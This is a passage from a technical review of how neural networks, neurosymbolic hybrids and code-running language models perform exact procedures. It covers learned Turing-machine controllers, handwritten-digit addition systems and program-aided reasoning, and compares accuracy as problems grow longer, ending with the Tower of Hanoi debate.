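where A[x_t] is a d × d matrix that belongs to that symbol. Two more matrices for the same symbol, B[x_t] and C[x_t], turn the old memory into scores for each symbol it could write and each move it could make:

ŝ_t = B[x_t] h_{t−1}  and  m̂_t = C[x_t] h_{t−1}

The controller takes the write and the move with the highest scores.

These matrices can store a Turing machine's table exactly. For example, a machine can track whether it has read an odd number of 1s by using h = (1, 0) for "even" and h = (0, 1) for "odd". The matrix for the symbol 0 leaves h unchanged, and the matrix for the symbol 1 swaps its two entries. Reading 1, 0, 1, 1 takes h from (1, 0) to (0, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and finally (0, 1), which is "odd". Any controller with d states fits into a DFST of size d in the same way. Zubić and colleagues use almost the same construction in their proof about state space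 models.

Training adjusts the matrices until the scores match the expert's choices. Every training set included all pairs of 1-digit numbers, which guaranteed that the basic cases appeared:

| Task | Expert's states | Training traces | Longest training number | DFST parameters | Longest numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 25 | 3 digits | 891 | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 250 | 3 digits | 8,227 | 5,000 digits |
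| Binary multiplication | 32 | 100 | 5 digits | 5,280 | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 162,108 | 1,000 digits |

The best networks passed every test at the longest length, including structured inputs such as a row of 5,000 nines added to another. That sum takes 50,070,010 steps, and the network has to match the expert's write and move at each one. If its errors were independent, it could average no more than about one error in 72 million steps to complete the sum correctly at least half the time. The tests used teacher forcing, but a network with a perfect score would also make no errors running on its own, apart from possible differences in rounding.

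The sum takes so many steps because the controller has only one position on the grid and must move back and forth between the numbers. The number of steps therefore grows with the square of the numbers' length. With one pointer per number, as in the interface of Malach and colleagues, it grows only in proportion to the length.

Papazov and colleagues tried nine training schedules for each task, but only 15 of the 36 networks reached the longest length on structured inputs. All nine binary addition networks handled random 5,000-digit numbers, but only five also passed the structured tests. Longer training didn't always help. One addition network could handle structured inputs of 2,630 digits after 200,000 updates, 1,062 after 300,000 and 5,000 after 400,000.

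The DFST isn't essential to the method. A plain recurrent network and a GRU, trained on the same small numbers of traces, also reached the longest lengths in binary addition and multiplication. Like the DFST, these controllers can keep track of a state from step to step. Most also avoided the wrong procedures described earlier, although nothing in the training data ruled those out. In a probabilistic variant of the DFST, networks two or three times the size of the expert were easily large enough to represent the wrong procedures, but 10 of 12 still passed the structured tests. Papazov and colleagues infer that this kind of training favours rules that keep working, but they can't yet explain why.

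### A learned interpreter

A *universal* Turing machine can also run other Turing machines. It reads another machine's description and input from its memory and carries out that machine's steps. The Python interpreter does the same for Python programs.

Papazov and colleagues trained a DFST with 4,335 parameters to imitate a universal expert. The expert can place three bookmarks on the grid and jump to them. One bookmark marks the simulated head, another marks the part of the program that belongs to the current state, and the third marks the instruction that the expert is decoding. For each simulated step, the controller:

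1. marks the simulated head and jumps to the current part of the program;
2. searches for the row that matches the symbol under the simulated head;
3. reads the code of the next state and moves the program bookmark to that state's rows;
4. returns to the simulated head, writes the new symbol and moves.

The network trained on 75 traces of five programs, with inputs of at most 5 symbols. It then ran those five programs and five new ones on inputs of 500 symbols and matched the expert at every step. Two of the original programs also grew with the input in these tests, from a setting of 5 to 500. The longest run, which copied a string, took more than 15 million steps. The program is stored on the grid, so the network can run a new one without further training.

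All three networks trained for 500,000 updates passed every test. With half as much training, they failed on one or two of the ten programs.

### What the proofs cover

Papazov and colleagues also proved some of their controllers correct at every length. They first converted the trained network into an ordinary table, using one of two methods. The first method runs the network on sample inputs, groups nearby memory values, and treats each group as a state. If two members of a group behave differently, the procedure restarts with smaller groups. The second method applies only to the variant that uses probabilities. Extra training pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, and rounding them gives the table.

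The researchers extracted eight controllers and proved that each one takes the same actions as its expert on valid inputs of any length. Each proof matches the controller's states with stages of the expert's procedure, checks every transition that can occur, and extends the result to any number of steps by induction. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers verified them with the help of programs that check each transition. The two universal controllers correctly simulate every Turing machine that works on binary inputs, for every nonempty input.

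| Task | States in the expert | States after grouping | States after rounding | Sample runs until the grouped table stopped changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 | 4 of 100 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | – | 143 of 250 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 | 42 of 100 |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | – | 1,870 of 2,000 |
| Universal machine | 15 | 44 | 28 | 23 of 100 |

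Rounding gave no decimal controllers because the variant with probabilities failed to learn decimal arithmetic, even on very small training sets.

The proofs cover the extracted tables, and Papazov and colleagues need an assumption to extend them to the neural networks. With grouping, they assume that no further run, however long, would change the table. Their evidence for this is in the last column. It is weak for decimal multiplication, where the table was still changing at run 1,870 of 2,000. The universal table has a gap that a further run could expose, because it has no entry for an empty input, so its proof excludes that case.

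When they account for rounding, they assume that the network's memory always stays close to a single state, and that the right action outscores the others by more than the combined effect of this deviation and rounding errors. Cai and colleagues needed no such assumption for the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, because recursion resets the network's memory at every call. A user who wants a guarantee from the DFST can run the extracted table instead of the network.

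### When nobody has the procedure

The process starts with the binary addition expert's table, which has 11 states, and ends with longer versions of it extracted from the trained networks, which have 17 and 22 states.

The known procedure produces the traces, determines what to write on the grid, and supplies the correct actions for scoring each step. The proofs also depend on it, because they show that the extracted table is equal to the procedure. The results are still informative about learning, since a network recovered an exact rule from 25 examples of at most 3 digits without ever seeing the rule's internal states. That could be useful where people can demonstrate a procedure but nobody has written it as a program.

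Malach and colleagues tested a case closer to this. They generated small codebases in which a variable failed to reach the function that needed it, and asked a coding agent built on a 32-billion-parameter language model to fix them. The prompt explained the bug and suggested a way of working, but the agent chose its own steps. The researchers kept the shorter successful attempts and trained Mamba and a transformer of similar size on them, using codebases of up to 16 files. The transformer fixed more than 90% of small codebases, outperforming Mamba. On codebases larger than any in training, Mamba kept much more of its accuracy than the transformer did, though its accuracy also declined as the codebases grew. Mamba had no such advantage when the training traces were single-turn, printing all the files at once and then making every change.

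He and Wu trained without traces, using only inputs and correct outputs. Their controller is a recurrent network with three counters that it can move forward, move back or reset, but whose values it cannot read. At each step it stores a record, and it can retrieve the record it stored the last time a counter had its current value. He and Wu designed this memory, but the network learned how to use it. To reverse a string, it moves a counter forward for each symbol it reads and back for each symbol it writes, and looks up the matching record each time.

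The model was trained on 15 benchmark tasks with inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. It solved nine tasks, meaning it averaged at least 99% accuracy on each. Five of those nine, including binary addition and reversing a string, were not solved by any LSTM or transformer. When trained on strings of at most 5 symbols and then given larger counters, it reversed a string of a million symbols without an error.

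Six tasks remained unsolved. On five of them, including multiplication and sorting, the controller didn't learn even the training lengths. The failure on multiplication has a theoretical explanation, since no machine of this kind can multiply bit by bit as fast as the digits arrive. Bracketed arithmetic is possible in principle, because He and Wu describe a procedure that would solve it with three counters, but training failed to find it.

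The network can still learn the wrong rule from short examples. When trained on binary sums of up to 10 symbols, it learned a rule that matched addition on every sum it had seen but not on longer ones. When trained on sums of up to 20 symbols, its accuracy at lengths 41 to 500 was between 97.5% and 99.1%.

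## Networks that recognise symbols for a fixed program

The small controllers that learned to add thousands of digits all received those digits as symbols. Digits on a handwritten form must first be recognised, which neural networks do well. In another family of hybrids, the network only recognises the symbols, and a fixed program written by a person does the rest.

The standard test uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of single handwritten digits. The input is two N-digit numbers, given as 2N images, and the answer is their sum. The program contains the rule of addition. The training examples give only the correct sum, with no labels for the individual images.

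Training is difficult if the program adds whole digits, because a small change to the network's parameters usually doesn't change which digits it chooses. The sum then stays the same, so it provides no gradient for training.

### How DeepProbLog learns from the sum

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) got round this by making the program work with probabilities. Their language, DeepProbLog, extends a logic language in which facts can have probabilities, and lets a neural network supply them. The program for single-digit sums has two lines. One attaches the network, which gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The other defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits.

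Suppose the images show 0 and 1, so the label is 1. Training on this example goes as follows:

1. The program works backwards from the label to find every pair of digits that adds up to 1. Only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 do.
2. The network reads the images. Say it gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image 0.2 and 0.6.
3. The program multiplies the probabilities within each pair and adds the results: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. This is the probability that the sum is 1.
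4. Training tries to raise this figure, which changes smoothly with the network's outputs. If the first image's probability of being a 0 goes up slightly, the total goes up by 0.6 times as much. For its probability of being a 1, the factor is only 0.2.
5. The usual training procedure carries these factors back into the network's parameters.

The label fits both pairs, but training pushes the first image towards 0 three times as hard as towards 1, because the second image already looks like a 1 to the network. Some labels fit only one pair. A sum of 0 must come from two 0s, and a sum of 18 from two 9s.

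After training on 30,000 pairs of images, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of single-digit sums right. An ordinary network that sorted pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums got 93.5%. With 300 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 67% and the ordinary network 24%, though DeepProbLog's results varied a great deal between runs. Manhaeve and colleagues attribute the difference to their network having to tell only 10 digits apart, while the ordinary one has to deal with 100 combinations of digits.

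### From one digit to longer numbers

Recognising a digit is the same task however many digits the number has, so Manhaeve and colleagues could reuse the network they had trained on single-digit sums, unchanged, in a program for two-digit numbers. The program got 93.4% of the sums right with this network and 95.2% with one trained on two-digit sums from the start, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

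The ordinary network couldn't be tested this way because its input has a fixed size. Trained from scratch on two-digit sums, it reached 61% accuracy with 15,000 examples and about 1% with 1,500. DeepProbLog reached 87% with 1,500.

The two-digit accuracy is about what the single-digit accuracy predicts. If 97.2% of columns are right, both columns are right 94.5% of the time. Accuracy falls on the longer numbers because they have more columns where the same kind of error can occur.

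The program has to be there when the network is used, not only during training. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of supplying the rule of addition. In one, the network read the digits and the program added them. In the other, the network predicted the sum itself, and the rule was used only in training, to penalise predictions that broke it. The two did equally well on single digits. On three-digit numbers, the network with the program got 94% of the sums right, the penalised network 2%, and a network with no rule at all 1%.

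### Reading errors on long numbers

Reading errors compound across the 2N images, so a reader that is right 99% of the time gets all of them right with probability 0.99^(2N). van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022), in *A-NESI*, used this figure as a yardstick for DeepProbLog and for their own system:

| Digits per number | 0.99^(2N) | DeepProbLog | A-NeSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
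| 2 | 96.1% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 92.3% | timed out | 92.6% |
| 15 | 74.0% | timed out | 75.9% |

The measured scores are close to the yardstick. A-NeSI's score at 15 digits, slightly higher than the others, implies that its network recognises about 99.1% of digits correctly. These scores can be raised only by improving the network, not the program, and even a network that recognised 99.9% of digits correctly would get only about 37% of 500-digit sums right.

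The systems in each row were trained and tested on numbers of the same length, so the table measures how errors accumulate, not length generalisation. The two-digit experiment with the single-digit network does test length generalisation, but only from one digit to two. The design suggests that accuracy would keep declining in the same way on longer numbers, as long as their images look like those in short numbers.

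### The cost of exact probabilities

DeepProbLog ran out of time at four digits because it considers every way of reaching the sum. Two single digits can add up to 13 in 6 ways, and two two-digit numbers can add up to 135 in 64 ways. Each further digit multiplies the count by about ten, so at 15 digits there are around 10^15 possibilities for a single training example. The general problem, *weighted model counting*, is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case.

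This heavy computation is needed mainly in training. Once a network reads digits well, an ordinary program can add the numbers formed from its most likely digit for each image, which takes very little compute at any length. A network trained on single-digit sums could therefore be used directly on 500-digit numbers. The heavy computation is needed when long sums are the only labels available, as with forms for which only the totals were recorded.

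A-NeSI approximates the exact calculation with a second neural network, which learns to predict the sum from the digit probabilities. The system generates training data for this network by inventing digit probabilities, drawing digits from them, and adding those digits with the exact program. The second network predicts the sum one digit at a time, so it needs about 10N outputs instead of one for each of the 2 × 10^N possible sums. The digit-reading network then trains on real images, with its errors passed back through the second network.

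The 60,000 training images make only 2,000 sums of 15-digit numbers. When van Krieken and colleagues trained the second network without the invented probabilities, using only those from the reader, accuracy at this length was 0.03%. The second network's approximation is also safer to use in training than for giving answers. At 15 digits, its answers were right 55% of the time, compared with 75.9% (the figure in the table) for exact addition with the same reader.

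The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of digits only if the program treats each number as a whole. The columns to the right affect a column only through the carry. A program can therefore start with the units and keep two running probabilities: that the digits so far match the label and produce a carry, and that they match and produce none. Each column has 200 cases, so 15-digit numbers need 3,000 in all.

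Derkinderen and colleagues measured both versions in their own system, DeepLog. With the whole-number version, going from one digit to four made each sum about 100,000 times slower on a graphics processor. With carrying, going from one digit to ten raised the time for a batch of sums only from 5.2 to 6.1 milliseconds. The system got 85% of the 10-digit sums right. Faster software alone doesn't stop the whole-number version from slowing down as numbers get longer. On an ordinary processor, DeepLog ran that version more than 50 times faster than the original DeepProbLog on three-digit numbers, but adding a fourth digit made DeepLog 80 times slower.

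**Longer numbers.** Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProofLog*, took the column-by-column calculation much further. Their system treats a proof as a series of choices, such as which digits to assign to the next column, and the network supplies the probability of each choice. When the number of distinct situations is manageable, as it is with carrying, the system can store results in a table and compute the probabilities exactly. The second column below is what a reader with 99.07% accuracy would achieve:

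| Digits per number | Expected | DeepProofLog | Training time | Test sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.9% | 94.0% | 25 minutes | 1,250 |
| 15 | 75.8% | 80.8% | 42 minutes | 333 |
| 100 | 15.4% | 37.8% | 106 minutes | 50 |
| 200 | 2.4% | 23.2% | 128 minutes | 25 |
| 500 | 0.009% | 6.0% | 469 minutes | 10 |

None of the six other systems in the comparison finished training on 100-digit numbers within 24 hours. A-NeSI took about 15 hours for 15 digits.

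DeepProofLog exceeds the expected accuracy by a wider margin as the numbers get longer. Its result at 100 digits implies that its network reads about 99.5% of digits correctly. Training on longer sums may make the network more accurate, but there is little evidence for the longest sums. Each test image appears in only one sum, so the 10,000 test images make only ten sums of two 500-digit numbers, and an average accuracy of 6% over five runs is three correct sums out of fifty.

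Jiao and colleagues also tried a version that samples possible proofs instead of computing the probabilities exactly. It got 76.9% of 15-digit sums right and none of those with 100 digits or more. Training finished but converged to a poor solution among the many possible digit assignments.

Addition suits these methods unusually well. Carrying reduces the computation it needs, but Derkinderen and colleagues warn that other problems don't generally allow a similar reduction. A Sudoku grid, for instance, can't be split into loosely connected parts, because every cell constrains its row, column and block. Van Krieken and colleagues trained systems to judge whether a grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku. On 4 × 4 grids, exact inference was right 87% of the time and A-NeSI 90%. On 9 × 9 grids, exact inference timed out and A-NeSI was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

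In another task, the network estimates the cost of crossing each tile of a game map, and a standard shortest-path program finds the route. A-NeSI combined with a sampling method was right 99% of the time on 12 × 12 maps. On 30 × 30 maps, six of ten runs scored above 93%, and the other four got stuck at around 25%. A larger problem can thus make the network harder to train, as well as giving it more tiles to read.

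### Right answers from wrong symbols

A correct sum doesn't prove that the network read the digits correctly. It might misread a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, and the sum would still be 8. In *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, Bembenek and Murray (2024) call a system *output correct* on an input if its final answer is right, and *symbol correct* if the network hands the right symbols to the program. If the program is correct, symbol correctness guarantees output correctness, but not the reverse.

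Output labels cannot guarantee symbol correctness in general. For example, a program might read two handwritten bits and answer whether they differ. If the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, it gets every symbol wrong, but the program's answer is always right because two bits differ exactly when their opposites do. More data, a better network or a better training method can't help, since both readings fit any possible set of examples equally well. Ruling out the wrong reading requires some information about the symbols themselves.

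Researchers call such solutions *reasoning shortcuts*. They are part of the "latent worlds problem", which van Krieken's *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) describes as one of two fundamental difficulties in training these hybrids.

Addition is less prone to this problem than the bit example. If the training data include two 3s with the label 6, a reader that gives every 3 the same value must read it as 3 to get the sum right. But this depends on which pairs appear in training. If every training pair has one even and one odd digit, a reader could mistake each even digit for the next one up and each odd digit for the next one down. It would read 3 + 4 as 2 + 5, and its sum would be correct for every such pair.

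The trick fails on longer numbers because a column can contain two even digits. The same reader would take 23 + 46 for 32 + 57 and answer 89 instead of 69. Its perfect score on single digits would not have revealed this problem. The failure differs from the gradual decline in the tables above, and 0.99^(2N) doesn't predict it.

Bembenek and Murray looked for shortcuts, where a network gets sums right while misreading the digits. They trained digit readers on 30,000 single-digit sums, using three training methods with 100 random starting points each. The first method weighs every digit pair that fits the label, as DeepProbLog does. In 6 of its 100 runs, the share of correct sums exceeded the share of correctly read pairs by at least 30 percentage points. The second method uses only the fitting pair closest to the network's current prediction, and it produced a gap that large in 7 runs. The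 third picks fitting pairs partly at random and never produced such a gap. However, when every training pair consisted of two equal digits, it failed in 10 of 100 runs, even though it started from a good digit reader.

In the failed runs, the network misread some images of a digit as a number k too high and others as a number k too low. The two errors cancelled in about half the test pairs. If each column of a 10-digit sum were right only half the time, the whole sum would be right about once in a thousand attempts. A score near 50% on single digits at least shows that something is wrong, unlike the perfect score in the even-and-odd example.

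A network that reads symbols correctly can be used with a new program without further training, for example subtraction instead of addition. Even a shortcut that always preserves the sum limits this reuse, because a network that reads 3 and 5 as two 4s would give 0 for 3 − 5.

Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog without numerical labels on sets of three images, where the third was the sum of the first two. The network quickly learned to classify every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 always satisfies the rule. They fixed this by penalising the network when its predictions within a batch were all alike. With a weak penalty the network still collapsed, and only a strong one gave the right digits every time.

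A few labelled symbols are often enough for networks to learn the intended reading. In another experiment, two networks each had to recognise one of two coins in an image, and the label showed only whether the coins had the same side up. Of 100 runs with only these labels, 11 found the intended reading, 33 found an equivalent one, such as heads and tails swapped, and 56 found no solution. When Manhaeve and colleagues added ten images in which one coin was also labelled, 92 runs found the intended reading.

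Labelling every symbol avoids the difficulty of learning from sums alone. In *Π-NeSy*, Baaj and Marquis (2025) first train the digit reader on labelled images, then connect it to the rules. They also avoid weighted model counting by replacing probabilities with degrees of possibility. The rules combine these by taking minimums and maximums, which needs roughly as much computation as multiplying a vector by a matrix. Because handwritten digits are easy to label, this training order is more sensible for them than learning from sums alone, which is worthwhile when individual symbols are hard to label.

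### Learning part of the program

So far the person has supplied the whole program and the network only the reading. The person can also write a *sketch*, a program with gaps, and let small networks learn to fill them. Manhaeve and colleagues tried this on two tasks where the inputs were ordinary symbols, so nothing could go wrong in the reading:

- **Addition.** The program moves through the columns from right to left. One network learns which digit to write and another learns the carry, from two digits and the incoming carry.
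- **Sorting.** The program carries out bubble sort, and a network learns whether to swap two neighbouring numbers.

The networks learned only from the final answer to each problem. After training on 2-digit numbers, DeepProbLog got every 64-digit sum right, and after training on lists of two numbers, it sorted every list of 64 correctly. The sorting test had only 32 lists, but sorting each one takes about 2,000 comparisons, so the network made about 64,000 correct swap decisions. The inputs to these networks are the same few cases at every length, each with a definite right answer. Images of handwritten digits all differ slightly, which is why accuracy on handwritten sums falls with length.

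Differentiable Forth, an earlier system of this kind built by Bošnjak and colleagues, did worse when trained on longer examples. It runs a continuous approximation of the sketch, so that training can pass corrections through every step. It did as well as DeepProbLog when trained on lists of two or three numbers. After training on lists of four, it sorted only 49% of 8-number lists and 21% of 64-number lists, because the record of steps became too long to train through reliably. DeepProbLog stayed at 100% with training lists of up to six numbers, although its training time rose from 11 seconds to about four minutes. When the sketch already contains the loop, short examples are enough and take less time to train on.

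Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) remove the sketch as well in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization*. Their system learns to read the symbols, work out how they fit together, and compute what each one means, using only inputs and final answers. Given a handwritten 2 + 3 × 9, one network turns the images into symbols, and a second arranges them in a tree with the multiplication below the addition. A short program for each symbol then computes its value from the values below it, giving 27 for the multiplication and then 29 for the addition.

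The system builds these programs from basic operations: zero, add one, subtract one, test for equality, "if", and the ability of a program to call itself. Li and colleagues prove that four of these (zero, add one, the equality test and "if") are enough to reproduce any finite set of examples. But their proof uses a lookup table that stores every answer, which is useless on a new input. Training has to find a program that works for inputs of any size, such as one that adds two numbers by calling itself and counting up by one each time.

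During training, the system computes an answer with its current reading, tree and programs. If the answer is wrong, it searches for small changes to any of the three that would produce the right answer, then trains each part on the repaired version. Li and colleagues report 100% accuracy on the generalisation tests of SCAN, the command-translation benchmark that the Neural-Symbolic Stack Machine had also solved, and of PCFG, a benchmark of string-editing commands. On HINT, a benchmark of handwritten arithmetic, their system beat the previous best accuracy by 23%. Unlike the stack machine, it didn't need its training examples ordered by difficulty.

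The repair step has the same weakness as learning from sums. If the system reads a handwritten 3 + 4 as 3 + 5 and the label is 7, changing either the 5 to a 4 or the 3 to a 2 repairs the answer. The second repair would train the network to misread a 3 it had read correctly. Other examples containing a 3 will usually correct this, but here the tree and the programs can also change, so a wrong answer has more possible explanations than when the program is fixed.

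## Language models that write a program and have it run

In the hybrids described so far, either a person wrote the exact program or a network had to learn one from examples. A large language model can write a new program for each question because its training text included a lot of code. An interpreter then runs the program and returns the answer.

### From a question to a program

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) described a method they call program-aided language models. They prompted OpenAI's Codex with a few example questions, each paired with a short Python program, followed by a new question. Codex wrote a program in the same style, and a standard Python interpreter ran it once. The method needs no extra training.

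One of the examples asks how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each:

| Line of the program | Value after Python runs it |
|---|---|
| `money_initial = 23` | 23 |
| `bagels = 5` | 5 |
| `bagel_cost = 3` | 3 |
| `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` | 15 |
| `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` | 8 |

The last line copies `money_left` into `answer`, so the result is 8. To write this program, a model has to find the three numbers in the question and work out that it should multiply before it subtracts, but it doesn't have to calculate 5 × 3. If Olivia started with $23,000,417, only the first line would change. Gao and colleagues say the descriptive names also matter, because they tie each line to something in the question.

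The interpreter prevents calculation errors, but it can't correct a wrong plan. In another of their questions, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. A model writing a chain of thought worked out 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the returned loaves should be added, so the answer is 74. A Python program with the same minus sign would also return 62.

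### Why the size of the input can drop out

A loop works on data of any length, so about three lines of Python can add up ten numbers or ten million. Sorting takes one line, because Python has a built-in command for it.

Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.999, independently of the others. If it writes a 60-token program to sort a list, the program is correct about 94% of the time, however long the list is. If it instead writes out a sorted list of 10,000 numbers at one token each, it will almost certainly make a mistake. The probability of getting N tokens right is q^N, where q is the accuracy per token, and N is the length of the program in the first case and the length of the list in the second.

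A language model that writes a general program and has it run should have about the same accuracy at every input size, because a correct program works for all sizes and a wrong one may fail on all of them. That accuracy depends on how often the model writes the right program. By contrast, a model that works through the steps itself does well on small problems and fails on large ones.

The size of the input stops mattering only if the program can get the data without the model retyping it. In one task in *PAL*, the model counts the vegetables in a sentence that also lists furniture and kitchen appliances. It writes a program containing a table of the vegetables and their quantities, and Python adds up the quantities. The model still has to decide which items are vegetables and copy each quantity, so the program grows with the sentence. Codex got 96.7% of such questions right with a program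 and 73.0% with a chain of thought.

### GSM-Hard

The best-known early test of this idea used larger numbers instead of longer lists. GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and about half the numbers in it are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to 7 digits. The story and the steps stayed the same. Codex solved these shares of the problems:

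| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program run by Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |

The text of the paper gives slightly different figures for GSM-Hard, 20.1% for chain of thought and 61.5% for programs.

To find out why chain of thought did badly, Gao and colleagues compared the model's working on the original and altered versions of 25 questions. In 16 of them, the working was nearly identical apart from the numbers, so the model had the right kind of plan but failed at the arithmetic. In the other nine, the large number may also have disturbed the plan.

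Accuracy with programs also fell by 11 percentage points, and Python's arithmetic can't be the reason. The model may have written worse programs when a question contained an unusual number. Some altered questions may also have stopped making sense, since a random 7-digit number can make a bakery sell more loaves than it bakes.

With small numbers, running code gave a modest advantage, and repeated sampling reduced it. When Gao and colleagues sampled 40 answers to each GSM8K question and took the most common one, accuracy rose to 78.0% with chain of thought and 80.4% with programs.

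These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the strongest models in Mohsenvand's tests handled numbers much longer than 7 digits without code.

### Models trained to reason in code

PAL runs one program at the end. In later systems, the model writes some code, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Researchers usually train models to do this with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely.

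Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters on 38,000 problems. An attempt earned 1 point if the final answer was right and lost 1 point otherwise. They raised the number of code runs allowed per problem from two to four during training, so that the model wouldn't settle too early on one way of working. They compared it with similar models on benchmarks that include MATH500 (competition problems), AIME 2024 (a hard American high-school competition) and OlymMATH (olympiad problems):

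| Model with 7 billion parameters | Runs code | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlymMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | No | 75.0% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | Yes | 78.8% | 25.8% | 18.4% |
| Oat-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning | No | 79.2% | 31.3% | 11.3% |
| Model of Bai and colleagues | Yes | 86.4% | 42.3% | 31.6% |

Code helped more on the harder problems. Geometry gained the least of the four subjects that Bai and colleagues compared. They also found that code that raised an error could still lead to a right answer, because the error message made the model revise its work. Code that ran without errors but contained a logical mistake did more harm, because there was no sign that the result was wrong.

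In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) argue that models trained this way often make poor use of the interpreter. A model may solve the whole problem in words and run code only to confirm the answer. It may also make a mistake in a calculation done in words and copy the wrong number into the next program, where Python cannot detect the error.

THINC-4B writes one short plan in words and then only code until it gives its answer. Its developers first trained it on 12,200 worked examples in this format from a larger model, and then used reinforcement learning. One of the test problems asks how many whole numbers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for two different positive whole numbers a and b. The model's plan included the identity a + b + ab = (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1 and a search through all the possibilities. Its first program ran this search and returned 70, which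 is correct. Four more programs checked the result, one by listing the 30 numbers that can't be written this way. For numbers up to 10,000, checking every pair by hand would take much longer, but only the limits in the program would change.

On five sets of competition problems, the average scores were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, words only | 65.0% |
| The same model with an interpreter but no further training | 62.6% |
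| ASTER-4B, trained to alternate between words and code | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, words only, about 60 times larger | 75.2% |
| THINC-4B | 78.1% |

The small model didn't benefit from an interpreter until it had learned how to use it. The first stage of training taught only the format, after which accuracy was 48.1%. Reinforcement learning then added 30 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are about 5 points either way, so THINC-4B's lead over the much larger model could be due to chance, but its lead over its own starting point is too large to be explained that way.

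THINC-4B's final answer appeared in the output of one of its programs in 99.2% of its attempts, compared with 88.4% for ReTool, a larger model that alternates between words and code. THINC-4B also recovered from failed code more often than ASTER-4B. It still reached the right answer about two times in three when its first three programs all crashed, and 33% of the time after five crashes. ASTER-4B recovered 52% of the time after one crash and 19% after five.

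Competition problems rarely need long arithmetic. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) used a language model to sort solved problems by what the code was for. The code more often tried small cases to find a pattern, or searched through many combinations, than did exact arithmetic. Compared with using a larger model that only writes text, code helped most with such searches. These gains may have a drawback, as *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that models with tools often wrote shallower reasoning even when their answers were right.

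All of these benchmarks have fixed problems, so they show that running code raises accuracy, but not how accuracy changes as the same problem gets larger. Researchers returned to puzzles to measure that.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle dropped sharply at around 7 or 8 disks, even when the prompt included the algorithm. They didn't let the models run code. The first published replies argued that the test measured the wrong thing.

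Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a function that prints the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves. The function can be very short. In Python it might be:

```python
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
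        hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

The program for solving the Tower of Hanoi is the same for 3 disks or 20. Listing all 32,767 moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, and the models in the original study could write at most 64,000. For answers in the form of a program, Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens.

This was a preliminary result. Lawsen gives no success rates and says in a footnote that the budget didn't allow enough trials for a strong statistical test. The function is also a standard beginner's exercise that a model can reproduce from memory, so success is weak evidence that it could work out an unfamiliar procedure.

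Lawsen's other argument, that the models ran out of space, explains only part of the collapse. A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before 9. Some of them did stop early and output a note that the full list would be too long. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, add that compounding errors would produce a similar curve.

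Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the space argument in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and starting each new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, in ten trials at each size. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

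Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a command that moved one disk in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. An exact program tracked the position, showed it to the model after every move, and blocked illegal moves. The models' accuracy collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they often went in loops. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact collapse points are uncertain.

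The interpreter in this test was as exact as Python, but the model still had to choose every move, 255 for 8 disks, and each choice could be wrong. Mamba succeeded with an interactive interface in the experiments of Malach and colleagues, but unlike these language models, it had been trained on traces of a correct procedure.

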